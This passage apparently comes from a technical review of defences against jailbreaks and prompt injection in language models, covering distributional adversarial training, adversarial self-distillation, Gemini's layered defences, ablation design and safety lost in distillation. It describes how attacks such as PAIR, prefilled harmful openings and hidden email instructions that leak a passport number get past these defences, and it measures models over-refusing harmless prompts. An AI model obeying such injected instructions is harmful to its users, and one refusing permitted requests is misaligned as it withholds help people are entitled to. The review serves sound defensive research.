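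Goldblum and colleagues also tried giving the teacher the attacked image, and both kinds of accuracy fell. Similarly, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that, with small perturbations on CIFAR-10, students did better when they learned from the teacher's internal features for clean images than from those for attacked ones. In the same study, ordinary teachers markedly lowered the student's certified accuracy, which counts only images for which a proof rules out any successful attack within a set limit. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines why some robust teachers fail, a question researchers are still working out.

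### Distributional Adversarial Training

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer, a language model chooses hundreds of words in a row, each depending on the words before it. Researchers therefore have to decide both which adversarial prompts to train the model on and what it should learn to write in response.

Hu and colleagues concentrated on the prompts. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), is the one that runs an embedding attack around prompts written by a diffusion language model. In the notation used earlier for embedding attacks, it solves

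$$\min_\theta\; \operatorname{mean}_{\hat y}\; \operatorname{mean}_{x \sim d(x \mid \hat y)}\; \max_\delta \big[\log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The diffusion model $d$ supplies prompts $x$ that naturally fit a harmful answer $\hat y$. The terms serve the same purposes as in the earlier three-term loss. The safe answer $y$ is a refusal, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting from its original predictions on ordinary conversations.

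Both the number of prompts and their effectiveness mattered. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the share of behaviours that fresh diffusion prompts could elicit from Llama-3-8B fell from 54% to 22%. They also compared the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts with the 16 least effective. At equal compliance on harmless requests, the model resisted 78% of behaviours after training on the most effective prompts and 39% after training on the least effective. It resisted 46% after training on a single effective prompt per behaviour.

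They support this with a bound. Suppose the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the largest gap between the probabilities that the diffusion model and the true distribution of prompts give to any event is at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Then the average loss on the diffusion model's prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the average on the true distribution. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ directly, because the true distribution of prompts behind harmful answers is unknown. The theorem explains why better prompts should help, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

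The best earlier method that Hu and colleagues tried, which mixes text and embedding attacks, left 77% of behaviours broken on Llama and 75% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 36% and 18% for DAT. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested DAT, the figures rose to 47% for Llama and 44% for Qwen, in both cases because of PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack. On Llama, PAIR broke 38% of behaviours in the retest, up from 8% in the original test, while the diffusion prompts broke 15%, down from 32%.

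DAT does less to control what the model writes. The training loss scores the model on two fixed texts, a refusal and a harmful answer, so it gives little direct guidance about replies that start differently. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 replies from the DAT version of Qwen to plain harmful requests and found that 99.66% were identical. Almost all of the original model's replies differed from one another.

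They also scored a fixed set of texts under each model. Compared with the original Qwen, DAT raised the average log-probability of its own stock refusal by 4.0 per token. It lowered that of refusals worded differently by 45.5 per token, which makes each token less likely by a factor of about $10^{20}$, and that of harmful answers by 105.8. Training had made the stock refusal more likely and almost everything else less likely, including other ways to refuse.

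To test how each model continues an unsafe reply, they supplied 59 openings of up to 16 tokens, taken from harmful answers the original Qwen had written. With no opening supplied, the DAT model almost always refused. With eight tokens supplied, it no longer refused directly, but it rarely went on to help. Most replies either stopped abruptly or repeated the same token in a loop. That may prevent harm, but the training objective doesn't require it, so there's little reason to expect it every time.

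### Self-distillation under attack

Adversarial Self-Distillation, by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, applies the teacher-student setup from robust distillation of image models to two copies of one language model. It trains on replies the model itself writes under attack.

Each round starts with about 228,000 attempts to break the current model on 100 training behaviours, using five families of attack. The researchers keep the successful ones, up to 16 for each combination of behaviour and attack family. The student then receives an attacked prompt and writes a reply of up to 256 tokens. If an automated judge rates the reply harmful, training compares the student's predictions with the teacher's at every token. The teacher's weights don't change during the round. The trained student becomes both teacher and student for the next round, which uses new attacks.

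If the student has begun the phishing email from the earlier example with "Sure, here is the email", the teacher receives the plain request for a phishing email followed by the same words. The teacher may then give a high probability to a continuation such as "but I can't help with that", and training makes the student more likely to produce it. Training on a fixed refusal would not have covered this case, because a refusal doesn't start with "Sure".

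At each token, the training loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad p(v) = \pi_\theta(v \mid x', y_{<t}), \quad q(v) = \pi_{\theta_0}(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The student $\pi_\theta$ receives the attacked prompt $x'$, the teacher $\pi_{\theta_0}$ receives the plain request $x$, and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. The sum runs over possible next tokens $v$. To save memory, the researchers compare the teacher's 100 most likely tokens individually and group all the others into one category.

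Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalises the student heavily for giving probability to tokens the teacher considers very unlikely. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the student gives the harmful one a 5% chance while the teacher gives it 0.01%. Reverse KL is then about 0.26, while forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability, is only about 0.05. *PolicyAlign* (2026) also uses reverse KL, on the grounds that safety training doesn't need the student to reproduce every acceptable reply, only to stop giving probability to unacceptable ones.

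A second term limits drift on harmless prompts. With $\mathcal{L}_h$ for the loss on harmful replies and $\mathcal{L}_b$ for the loss on harmless ones, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_h + \lambda_b \mathcal{L}_b.$$

For $\mathcal{L}_b$, the student answers eight ordinary prompts per update, and the teacher receives the same prompts. The loss therefore rises whenever the student answers harmless requests differently from how it did at the start of the round.

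*RAISED* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompt injection. The teacher sees a clean history of an agent's work, while the student sees either the same history or a version with hidden instructions added. The student learns to continue the original task in both cases. The method uses forward KL on text recorded in advance, so it doesn't train the student on its own mistakes.

### What the propositions establish

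Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove three propositions about recovery, in which a model begins to comply but eventually refuses. The first applies when training never evaluates the model at a particular compliant opening or anywhere after it. Two models can then have the same training loss even though one always recovers from that opening and the other never does. Their refusal rates from the start of a reply differ by no more than the chance of reaching that opening. If that chance is 0.1%, the models would look almost identical in an ordinary test, but an attacker who can force the opening would succeed every time against the second model and never against the first.

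DAT evaluates the model partway through some harmful answers, because it makes the words of those answers less likely. But the second proposition shows that this doesn't determine whether the model recovers. Once training has ruled out one harmful next word, the loss is the same whether the model switches to a refusal or to a different harmful wording.

The third gives self-distillation a form of guarantee. Let $r_S(w)$ be the student's chance of eventually refusing the attacked request after an opening $w$, and let $r_T(w)$ be the teacher's chance of refusing the plain request after the same opening. Then

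$$|r_S(w) - r_T(w)| \le \sqrt{K(w)/2},$$

where $K(w)$ is the expected total of the token divergences over the rest of the student's reply. The proof adds up the divergences token by token and then applies Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far two distributions can disagree about any event.

The bound guarantees a gap of at most ten percentage points only if $K(w)$ is no more than 0.02, which is an average of 0.0001 per token over 200 tokens. Once $K(w)$ reaches 2, the bound is 100 percentage points and is uninformative. The researchers don't claim to meet such limits in practice. Their training averages the token losses instead of adding them up, groups rare tokens together, and uses only replies judged harmful, so a low training loss doesn't ensure a small $K(w)$. The first two propositions also assume that training can change a model's predictions at one point without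 affecting them elsewhere. Real networks use the same weights everywhere, so learning one refusal can improve recovery at points the loss never evaluates.

The guarantee also depends on a safe teacher. If the teacher recovers from an unsafe opening only 60% of the time, a student that matches it perfectly will too. Akhondzadeh and colleagues drop a behaviour if the teacher complies with the plain request, but that check covers only replies the teacher writes from the beginning. It doesn't test whether the teacher recovers halfway through a harmful answer that the student has written. *EOPSA* (2026) finds that the teacher's guidance collapses late in a reply that began unsafely.

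A developer can strengthen the teacher by instructing it to refuse. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did this for Llama but not for Qwen. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) chooses such instructions by measuring how often they change an unsafe answer to a harmful request into a safe one. When the request is harmless, it instructs the teacher to be helpful instead. Google instead used a prompted teacher to produce training data for its Gemini models. *EOPSA* finds that extra instructions also change the teacher's style, so the student spends part of its training copying differences that have nothing to do with safety.

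### Results on Qwen and Llama

The tests used 100 harmful behaviours that were not in the training set. The share of behaviours broken is the best-of-attacks rate over five attacks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and training | Behaviours broken | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen, DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
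| Qwen, self-distillation | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen, DAT then self-distillation | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama, DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
| Llama, self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

Both methods left Qwen open to diffusion prompts on 11% of behaviours. Self-distillation's advantage came almost entirely from PAIR, which succeeded on 35% of behaviours with DAT and 3% with self-distillation. The self-distilled model had trained on PAIR attacks, though on other behaviours, while DAT had trained only on diffusion prompts and embedding attacks. Apart from repeated plain requests, every attack in the test belonged to a family that the self-distilled Qwen had trained on. Part of the difference between 44% and 14% may therefore come from the training attacks and not from distillation. A test with an unfamiliar family of attacks would help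 separate the two effects.

On Llama, the attacks using optimised suffixes, rewriting or diffusion prompts all failed against the self-distilled model. The plain request, repeated 1,000 times, accounted for five of the eight broken behaviours, and random perturbations of it accounted for the other three. DAT resisted both attacks on every behaviour. The 8% also slightly favours the self-distilled model, because the researchers ran ten rounds and reported the seventh, which had the lowest score on the test behaviours. The ninth and tenth rounds gave 14% and 16%.

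The combined version of Qwen started from the released DAT model and went through two rounds of self-distillation. Only 144 of about 228,000 attacks succeeded against the DAT model in training, 130 of them by PAIR, so the weakness left for self-distillation to repair was narrow. The share of broken behaviours fell to 13% after one round and 1% after two. The result supports using the methods together, since DAT supplies varied prompts and self-distillation then works on the remaining failures.

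But the combined model was also as repetitive as DAT, giving the same refusal in 99.89% of sampled replies to plain harmful requests. Self-distillation copies a teacher, in this case the DAT model, so it was unlikely to introduce other refusals. The test with supplied openings didn't include the combined model, which had the lowest attack success, so it's unclear whether that model can recover once a reply has begun unsafely.

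The evidence on recovery is mixed for the separately trained models. On Qwen, self-distillation produced more refusals than DAT for every length of opening, although the difference narrowed as the openings grew longer. On Llama, both models complied 9% of the time after an eight-token opening, but the DAT model refused explicitly more often (16% of the time compared with 6%). After 16 tokens, the self-distilled model complied 13% of the time and the DAT model 11%. The theory would suggest an advantage for self-distillation on both Qwen and Llama, but it appeared only on Qwen.

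Each version was trained only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with the random seed. With 100 test behaviours, a measured rate of 14% is statistically compatible with a true rate of roughly 8% to 22%, and a measured 1% with anything up to about 5%. Small details of the test can also affect the results. When the researchers rebuilt the optimised prompts with one extra space, the success rate against the original Qwen fell from 91% to 83%.

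Neither Hu and colleagues nor Akhondzadeh and colleagues added an output filter, so their results don't show how many of the remaining failures a filter would miss. A filter that also reads the prompt might catch Llama's failures fairly easily, since most followed an undisguised harmful request. Qwen's failures could be harder to catch because they followed prompts that fit a harmful answer but didn't necessarily look like the original request.

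### Better judgement or broader refusal

A model can resist more attacks because it recognises harmful requests better or because it refuses more of everything. Akhondzadeh and colleagues removed the harmless-prompt term to show how easily the second can happen. They trained four versions of Llama for one round on the same attacks, two with self-distillation and two with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's reply to the plain request.

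| Llama-3-8B after one round | Behaviours broken | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, with harmless-prompt term | 98% | 75.6% | 63.9% |
| Self-distillation, without it | 1% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning, with harmless-prompt term | 51% | 40.4% | 63.9% |
| Fine-tuning, without it | 4% | 1.2% | 63.5% |

Without the term, self-distillation reached the same 1% as the best version of Qwen, but the model answered none of the 250 harmless prompts. Its MMLU score was less than one point below the original model's, so it would have looked like an excellent defence if judged only on MMLU and the attack results.

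The ablation shows that the term prevents near-total refusal. It doesn't show that self-distillation is better than fine-tuning, because one round of self-distillation with the term hardly made the model safer. Further rounds of fine-tuning reduced the share of broken behaviours to 2%, but by then the model answered only 3.6% of harmless prompts.

Qwen shows clear signs of broader refusal. XSTest groups its prompts by type, with 25 in each group. For harmless uses of words that have a violent meaning, the original model refused 8% of prompts, DAT 20%, and self-distillation 68%. For figurative language, the figures were 4%, 28% and 64%. Self-distillation refused more often than DAT in eight of the ten groups, which suggests that the self-distilled model was reacting to alarming words. It refused less often than DAT on questions about historical events, at 44% compared with 56%.

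The 31.2% score may slightly understate how useful the self-distilled Qwen is. Of its refusals, 169 were indirect and one was flat, while DAT gave 11 indirect refusals and 112 flat ones. Some of the self-distilled model's indirect refusals contained the answer anyway. When asked how to end a Python process, for example, it called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands. This is still a failure, because the user has to read past an accusation to get an ordinary answer, but it differs from getting no answer.

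The Llama results are better evidence that the model had learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. After three rounds, the self-distilled model answered 60% of harmless prompts and attacks broke 34% of behaviours. The DAT model answered 42% and attacks broke 47%. Refusing more of everything couldn't make the self-distilled model better on both measures. But half of the 1,000 harmless prompts used to limit drift in the self-distilled Llama were chosen because they resemble harmful ones. DAT used no such prompts, and neither did the self-distilled Qwen, which refused so much more. The choice of harmless prompts might explain a good part of Llama's advantage.

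A fair comparison would use the same attacks and harmless prompts for both methods, and train several versions of each with different weights on the harmless-prompt term. Plotting attack success against the share of harmless prompts answered would then show whether one method is safer at the same level of helpfulness. Hu and colleagues made this kind of plot for DAT and earlier methods on Llama, and DAT did better across the settings they tried. For self-distillation on Qwen, no version with a full set of attack results answered close to DAT's 50% of harmless prompts. After the first round, the model answered 70% and attacks succeeded on 90% of behaviours. After the third, it answered 26% and attacks succeeded on 22%. After the second, it answered 40%, but the researchers tested it only on repeated plain requests.

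The comparison should also include pairs of requests that share alarming words but where only one request is harmful. If a model refuses only the harmful one, it has learned something about the request rather than just to avoid the words, which would lead it to refuse both.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* is an October 2026 preprint with no known independent replication. DAT has had only a partial check, since the retest didn't repeat the training. *PolicyAlign*, *RAISED* and other recent self-distillation studies make the general approach more plausible, but they use different teachers, training data and attacks, so they don't confirm the figures for Qwen and Llama. A replication would need to repeat the training with several random seeds and test the model against attacks that weren't used in training.

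## Experiments that add outside safeguards to an adversarially trained model

The experiments on Qwen and Llama tested the trained models without outside safeguards. In a study of prompt injection published in May 2025, Google DeepMind adversarially trained Gemini and then attacked the trained model with and without an extra safeguard.

The attacks targeted Gemini as an agent, a model that can use tools such as a user's email account. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's emails, one of which contains hidden text telling Gemini to send the user's passport number to a stranger. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the number. Because the user's request is harmless, Gemini should ignore the hidden text and write the summary rather than refuse. Researchers therefore have to count finished tasks as well as failed attacks.

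### How Gemini was trained

To build the training data, the researchers first produced varied scenarios in which an agent reads untrusted material while working for a user. They then attacked Gemini in these scenarios and kept the attacks that succeeded. To get an example of correct behaviour for each of those attacks, they warned a model not to obey commands in the material it read and had it respond to the attacked request. A classifier screened the responses, and the ones that passed became training examples.

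This procedure uses all three parts of a hybrid defence, two of them in unusual ways. The instructed model is the teacher, and Gemini is the student that learns to give the same responses without the instruction. Gemini learns from finished responses, whereas the student in the self-distillation of Akhondzadeh and colleagues learns from its own replies. Gemini therefore gets less guidance on how to recover once it has started to follow an attacker.

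The classifier filters training data and doesn't check what Gemini writes for users. If it misses a bad reply, Gemini trains on that reply as an example of good behaviour, whereas a bad reply missed by an output filter reaches one user. The tests below measure the three steps together, so they can't show how much the teacher or the classifier contributed.

### Old attacks and new ones

Adversarial training cut the success rate of attacks that predated it from 92% to 18% of attacked requests, a reduction of 74 percentage points, or 80% of the original rate. When the researchers ran adaptive attacks against the trained model, the average reduction was only about 47%. Training therefore helped much less against adaptive attacks, whether the 47% is in percentage points or relative to the original rate.

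The average also includes some very poor results. In a scenario outside the training data, one adaptive attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. An attacker who can choose the scenario would choose that one, so the good results elsewhere would not protect the user.

Attacks found against an earlier version of a model stop working once training repairs the weaknesses they exploit, even if the model has others. An adaptive attack searches for weaknesses in the current model. Google's technical report on the same family of models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), uses similar automated attacks and gives the highest success rate among the injections they produced, so comparing two models this way is fair only if both faced the same amount of searching.

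*TRACER* (2026), which presents a later training method against prompt injection, claims robustness only to known attacks and others from the same families, and recommends adding safeguards that operate while the model runs. Its training and test sets contained different school mathematics problems but deliberately shared the same families of attack. The model resisted templates and paraphrases that it hadn't trained on, so it had learned more than the exact wording of the attacks, but stronger adaptive attacks still exposed weaknesses.

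The gap between fixed and adaptive tests also appears outside Gemini and adversarial training. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, each without other layers. They bypassed all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most defences had found attack success rates near zero.

OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap by letting the attacker adapt during training. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, argue that collections of attacks from people, prompted models and real traffic are too small, so a model trained on them can overfit to their patterns and remain vulnerable to other attacks. They trained an attacker model alongside a varied group of defender models. The attacker earns a reward for making a defender fail, unless its attack breaks the rules of the exercise. The defender earns a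 reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Without the second condition, a defender could score perfectly by abandoning its task whenever it read something suspicious.

The attacker does the inner search in the nested objective from the first section. It keeps improving as the defenders do, whereas Gemini's training relied on attacks that had worked against the model at one stage. The researchers used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, and describe the result as the largest documented safety training run. The trained attacker reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, which the researchers say is more robust to prompt injection than any of the company's earlier models.

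They also write that robustness "remains far from solved". Their training assumes an attacker who controls one tool response or a small set of ordinary files, which is realistic for many attacks but doesn't cover someone with wider access. The results come from the developer and concern the effect of training on the model, so they don't show how much another safeguard would add.

### Adding a protective instruction

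Google DeepMind's combination test addresses that question directly. The researchers gave the adversarially trained model a protective instruction of the kind that the teacher had used during training. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Protective instruction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | No | 94.6% |
| Older Gemini, not adversarially trained | Yes | 10.8% |
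| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | Yes | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5, not adversarially trained | Yes | Not tested |

The first and third rows are comparable because only the instruction differs. In this scenario, the protective instruction reduced this attack's success rate on the adversarially trained model by 88.4 percentage points, a relative reduction of 93%.

It is harder to say whether adversarial training helped a model that already had the instruction. The success rate was 43% lower with both defences than with the instruction alone, but the two figures come from different base models. Gemini 2.5 may follow instructions better than its predecessor, in which case it would have obeyed the protective instruction more often even without adversarial training.

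A more capable model can also be easier to exploit, because it is better at following hidden instructions. *Gemini 2.5* reports that some attacks succeeded less often against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite than against the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash, and attributes this to the smaller model's lower capability rather than to greater resilience. The change of base model could therefore have made adversarial training look more or less effective than it was.

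The missing result, for the newer model with the instruction but without adversarial training, would largely show how much training contributed. If that model had scored 20%, training would have reduced the success rate by about two-thirds, to 6.2%. If it had also scored 6.2%, training would have added nothing to the instruction in this scenario. Multiplying 94.6% by 10.8% to predict a rate of 10.2% can't replace this result, because the calculation assumes independent failures and combines figures from two base models.

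The gap between 10.8% and 6.2% is also small enough for the number of trials to matter. Chance could easily produce it with 200 attacked requests behind each figure, but would be an unlikely explanation with 500. This calculation accounts only for variation between requests, not between runs of the attack.

The 94.6% result also shows a limit of the distillation step. Gemini, the student, had trained on responses from a model with a protective instruction. An older model with the instruction resisted about 89% of attacks in this scenario, but the student resisted only about 5% without it. Most of the instruction's protection had failed to carry over to a situation that the training examples didn't include. The protection returned when the researchers restored the instruction, which suggests that the model could still behave safely here but needed the instruction to do so.

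These figures don't show how much protection an output filter would add. An instruction relies on the model under attack, which processes the warning and the attacker's text together and can be led to disregard the warning. An output filter checks the result separately. In the email example, it could block the message containing the passport number even after Gemini tried to send it, unless the message looked harmless.

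*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests the same models with and without a protective instruction, a comparison that the Gemini study lacks. The instruction is to ignore commands in tool outputs and continue with the user's task. For one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, adding the instruction lowered the attack success rate from 0.9% to zero on one benchmark and from 2.3% to zero on another. Task completion fell by 2.1 percentage points on one benchmark and didn't change on the other.

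The design is better than in the Gemini test, but the attacks were much weaker. The benchmarks used their standard attack, which nobody had designed to overcome the instruction and which almost never worked even without it, so the instruction could have improved the results by at most 2.3 percentage points. The test shows that such an instruction may make an agent slightly less useful, but it gives almost no information about how well the instruction would work against the kind of attack that reached a 94.6% success rate on Gemini.

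### Filters around models without this training

Experiments with real filters have a different limitation, which is that the model behind the filter often has only ordinary safety training rather than adversarial training. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that a pipeline of input and output filters around an ordinary instruction-tuned model stopped every standard attack on a set of clearly harmful requests, but an attack designed for the pipeline succeeded on 71% of those requests.

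The benefit also depends heavily on which filter a developer adds. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments on Vicuna, the automated search for natural-sounding prompts succeeded in 74% of 300 attempts without any safeguard. With the guard model, the rate was 3%. Five of the six other safeguards made no difference that the study could distinguish from chance. The rate was 75% with one activation probe and 73% with another.

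The guard model caught attacks on Vicuna, but adversarial training might already stop many of them. A test on Vicuna alone therefore can't show how much the guard model would add to an adversarially trained model.

The same experiments show how a grading problem can distort a filter's apparent value. The automated grader returned no score for 240 replies, 197 of them from the search for natural-sounding prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed resolved these cases and found that 152 of the 197 were successful attacks. Counting all the unscored replies as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each affected defence. The guard model had no unscored replies under this search because it blocked almost everything before grading. The error would therefore have made the weak safeguards look better without changing the guard model's result.

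Google has also built activation probes for Gemini. One of the test sets in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is called Adaptive Red Teaming, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each of the set's jailbreaks in a single pass. The researchers first tried a method that revised each prompt based on whether it had worked, but dropped it because the results weren't significantly better. An automated check confirmed that the replies were harmful. The prompts are varied, but they don't change in response to what the probe catches, so a good score is evidence about fixed attacks.

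### Later Gemini models

Google now puts several more layers around Gemini. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, classifiers scan web pages, emails and files for hidden instructions before the main model plans its next step. The model then checks for signs of injection. Fixed rules limit which web addresses it can open or send information to. Another component, the Action Safety Agent, compares a proposed action with the user's original request and the steps taken so far, and can prompt the user to confirm it.

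The Action Safety Agent is the nearest equivalent here to an exchange classifier, but it evaluates actions instead of text, so it could also catch a harmless-looking email to the wrong person. Unlike a classifier, the fixed rules can block a suspicious address without detecting the attack behind it, though they offer no protection if the attacker can use an allowed address.

Google says it uses these layers because "prompt injection cannot be solved by system prompts alone". It chose not to rely on a protective instruction, even though one looked extremely effective in the 2025 figures. Google also reports that its security teams attack the whole system before launch, with hidden instructions in shared documents, emails and web pages. The page describing these tests gives no success rates, so outsiders can't use the tests to work out how much each layer adds.

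Google DeepMind describes a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, as its "most resilient model yet" against indirect prompt injection. The claim comes from the developer's launch material and has no accompanying figure there. Independent measurements exist for some of the smaller Gemini models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, scored each attacked run in two ways, with a language model as judge and with a simple automatic rule:

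| Model | Attacked runs | Success rate, language model as judge | Success rate, automatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 799 | 23.2% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 706 | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 94 | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 599 | 41.9% | 36.2% |

These figures show no steady progress from one generation to the next. The newer Flash-Lite model followed the attacker's instructions more than twice as often as the older one. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it had only 94 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. The average across all the benchmark's models, which come from several developers, was 19.6% by the first measure and 15.4% by the second.

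The comparison has the same weakness as the one between Gemini's base models, because the newer Flash-Lite may also be better at completing whatever task it accepts. *INFUSE* includes a warning about an extreme case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, had an attack success rate of only 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. An agent that stops early may do so before it would have obeyed the attacker. The table's figures also can't be compared with the 94.6% and 6.2% from the combination test, because the attacks, tasks and models all differ.

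### Removing one layer at a time

No known study has taken a system that combines adversarial training, an output filter and distillation and removed each in turn. The Gemini study used similar components, but its filter and teacher operated only during training, and its test of combined defences varied an instruction. Human red-teamers have attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers together with the model they protect, but those tests vary the filter rather than how the model was trained.

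Studies of other layered defences remove components more often. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection and found that 16 measured the contribution of each part by removing it or testing it separately. One tested every combination of its layers. The comparison doesn't record which of these systems used adversarial training or distillation, so it provides little evidence about the three layers discussed here, but it does show how easily such experiments can mislead.

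Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's main example is BARBICAN, a gateway their own research group built to check the messages between an agent and its tools. Its early stages settle the clear cases and send uncertain ones to a small neural classifier. The gateway blocks any case that remains unresolved. They wanted to know how much the classifier contributed to the results on 25,000 prompts.

The researchers switched the classifier off and counted the decisions that changed, but the count depended on the outcome they chose for the prompts that would have gone to it. Across the versions they tried, it ranged from 12 to 674. When they instead left the classifier in place and replaced its verdict with a constant, at most 152 decisions could change. All 152 were attacks that a verdict of "harmless" would have let through.

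The rules around the classifier explain this result. In the normal run, 7,453 prompts reached the classifier, which classified 1,342 as harmless. The gateway let only 12 of these through and blocked the other 1,330. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then corrected a fault in the classifier and, separately, replaced it with a much stronger one. Neither change had much effect, because the system hardly used the classifier's labels. A developer who looked only at the classifier's accuracy would have expected a clear improvement.

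Only one study of the 19 defences stated what happened to a stage's inputs when that stage was removed. None reported how many of the inputs reaching a later stage were attacks and how many were harmless. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a filter failed to improve a system because it was inaccurate or because the earlier stages had left it almost nothing useful to do.

Removing layers from a hybrid defence would be harder still. A developer can switch off an output filter by letting every reply through, but adversarial training and distillation change the model's weights, so testing without them means training another model. In the Gemini procedure, the teacher provides the correct responses to the attacks. Without it, the researchers would have to get responses elsewhere, for instance from people, and the result would measure the teacher's value relative to that source.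 A model without adversarial training should receive the same amount of ordinary training instead, or the comparison would mix the effect of the attacks with the effect of extra training.

If the filter is an activation probe, it would also need retraining for each version of the model, because the activations it reads would differ. Without retraining, a poor result might only mean that the probe no longer suited the model.

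Removing each layer in turn requires four versions of the system, the complete one and three with a layer missing. That would show what each layer adds to the other two, but not whether two layers stop the same attacks. If either adversarial training or the filter could stop a certain attack, removing only one would change nothing, and both would appear useless. Detecting this requires testing all eight combinations, including the system with no layers. Each combination needs its own adaptive attack, since one developed against the complete system may be partly designed to defeat a layer that a simpler version doesn't have.

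The number of trials also grows quickly. Suppose the complete system has an attack success rate of 3.1% and removing one layer raises it to 6.2%. Researchers would need about 720 independent attacked requests for each version, or almost 5,800 for all eight, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to send harmless requests to every version, because a layer that stops few additional attacks may still cause many additional refusals.

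## Experiments on what distillation keeps and loses

After a developer distils a safe chatbot into a smaller one to cut costs, users and attackers interact with the smaller model, which may not refuse everything the original refused.

### Why refusals can disappear

Suppose the teacher refuses a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts in the student's training set. The distillation loss is then a weighted average:

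$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusals}}(\theta).$$

If every prompt is harmless, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the loss does not depend on whether the student refuses harmful requests. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, refusals carry a thousandth of the weight, so the student can get them wrong and still have a low loss. A training set with many plain harmful requests may still contain no jailbreaks. A student trained on it could learn to refuse those requests without learning to resist attacks, much as the image classifiers described earlier often lost robustness when they learned only from clean images.

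The student's behaviour on other prompts depends partly on its starting weights. If it starts without safety training, harmless examples won't teach it to refuse. A student that starts as a safety-trained chatbot already refuses harmful requests, but training it on harmless tasks can weaken those refusals because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students across several model families became better at their tasks but complied with more harmful requests. The prompt templates used in training made the problem worse. All the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The researchers expect the same problem when developers train all the weights, though its size may differ.

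Developers can also benefit when a student copies only some of its teacher's behaviour. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the researchers steered the teacher towards refusal, which made it refuse nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students learned safer behaviour without copying this over-refusal.

The training prompts don't fully determine what a student model learns. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which students acquired a modified teacher's traits from training data unrelated to those traits. Developers therefore need to test the student's safety directly, even when its training data look harmless.

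### Distilling refusals across languages

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added harmful prompts and the teacher's refusals to the training set in ten languages and found that this could make students less safe.

The researchers sent 28,190 harmful prompts to the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, and trained three smaller chatbots on its replies. They had to use this response-based distillation because o1-mini doesn't reveal its probabilities. The students were Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, all of which already had some safety training. The researchers used LoRA to train about 0.5% of each student's parameters.

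They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, which the training set lacked. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, classified each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsense or irrelevant text). By this measure, attacks on the teacher succeeded for 3.1% of prompts.

| Student | Measure | Before distillation | All teacher replies | Simple refusals only |
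|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Attack success | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| | Maths accuracy | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Attack success | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| | Maths accuracy | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Attack success | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| | Maths accuracy | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

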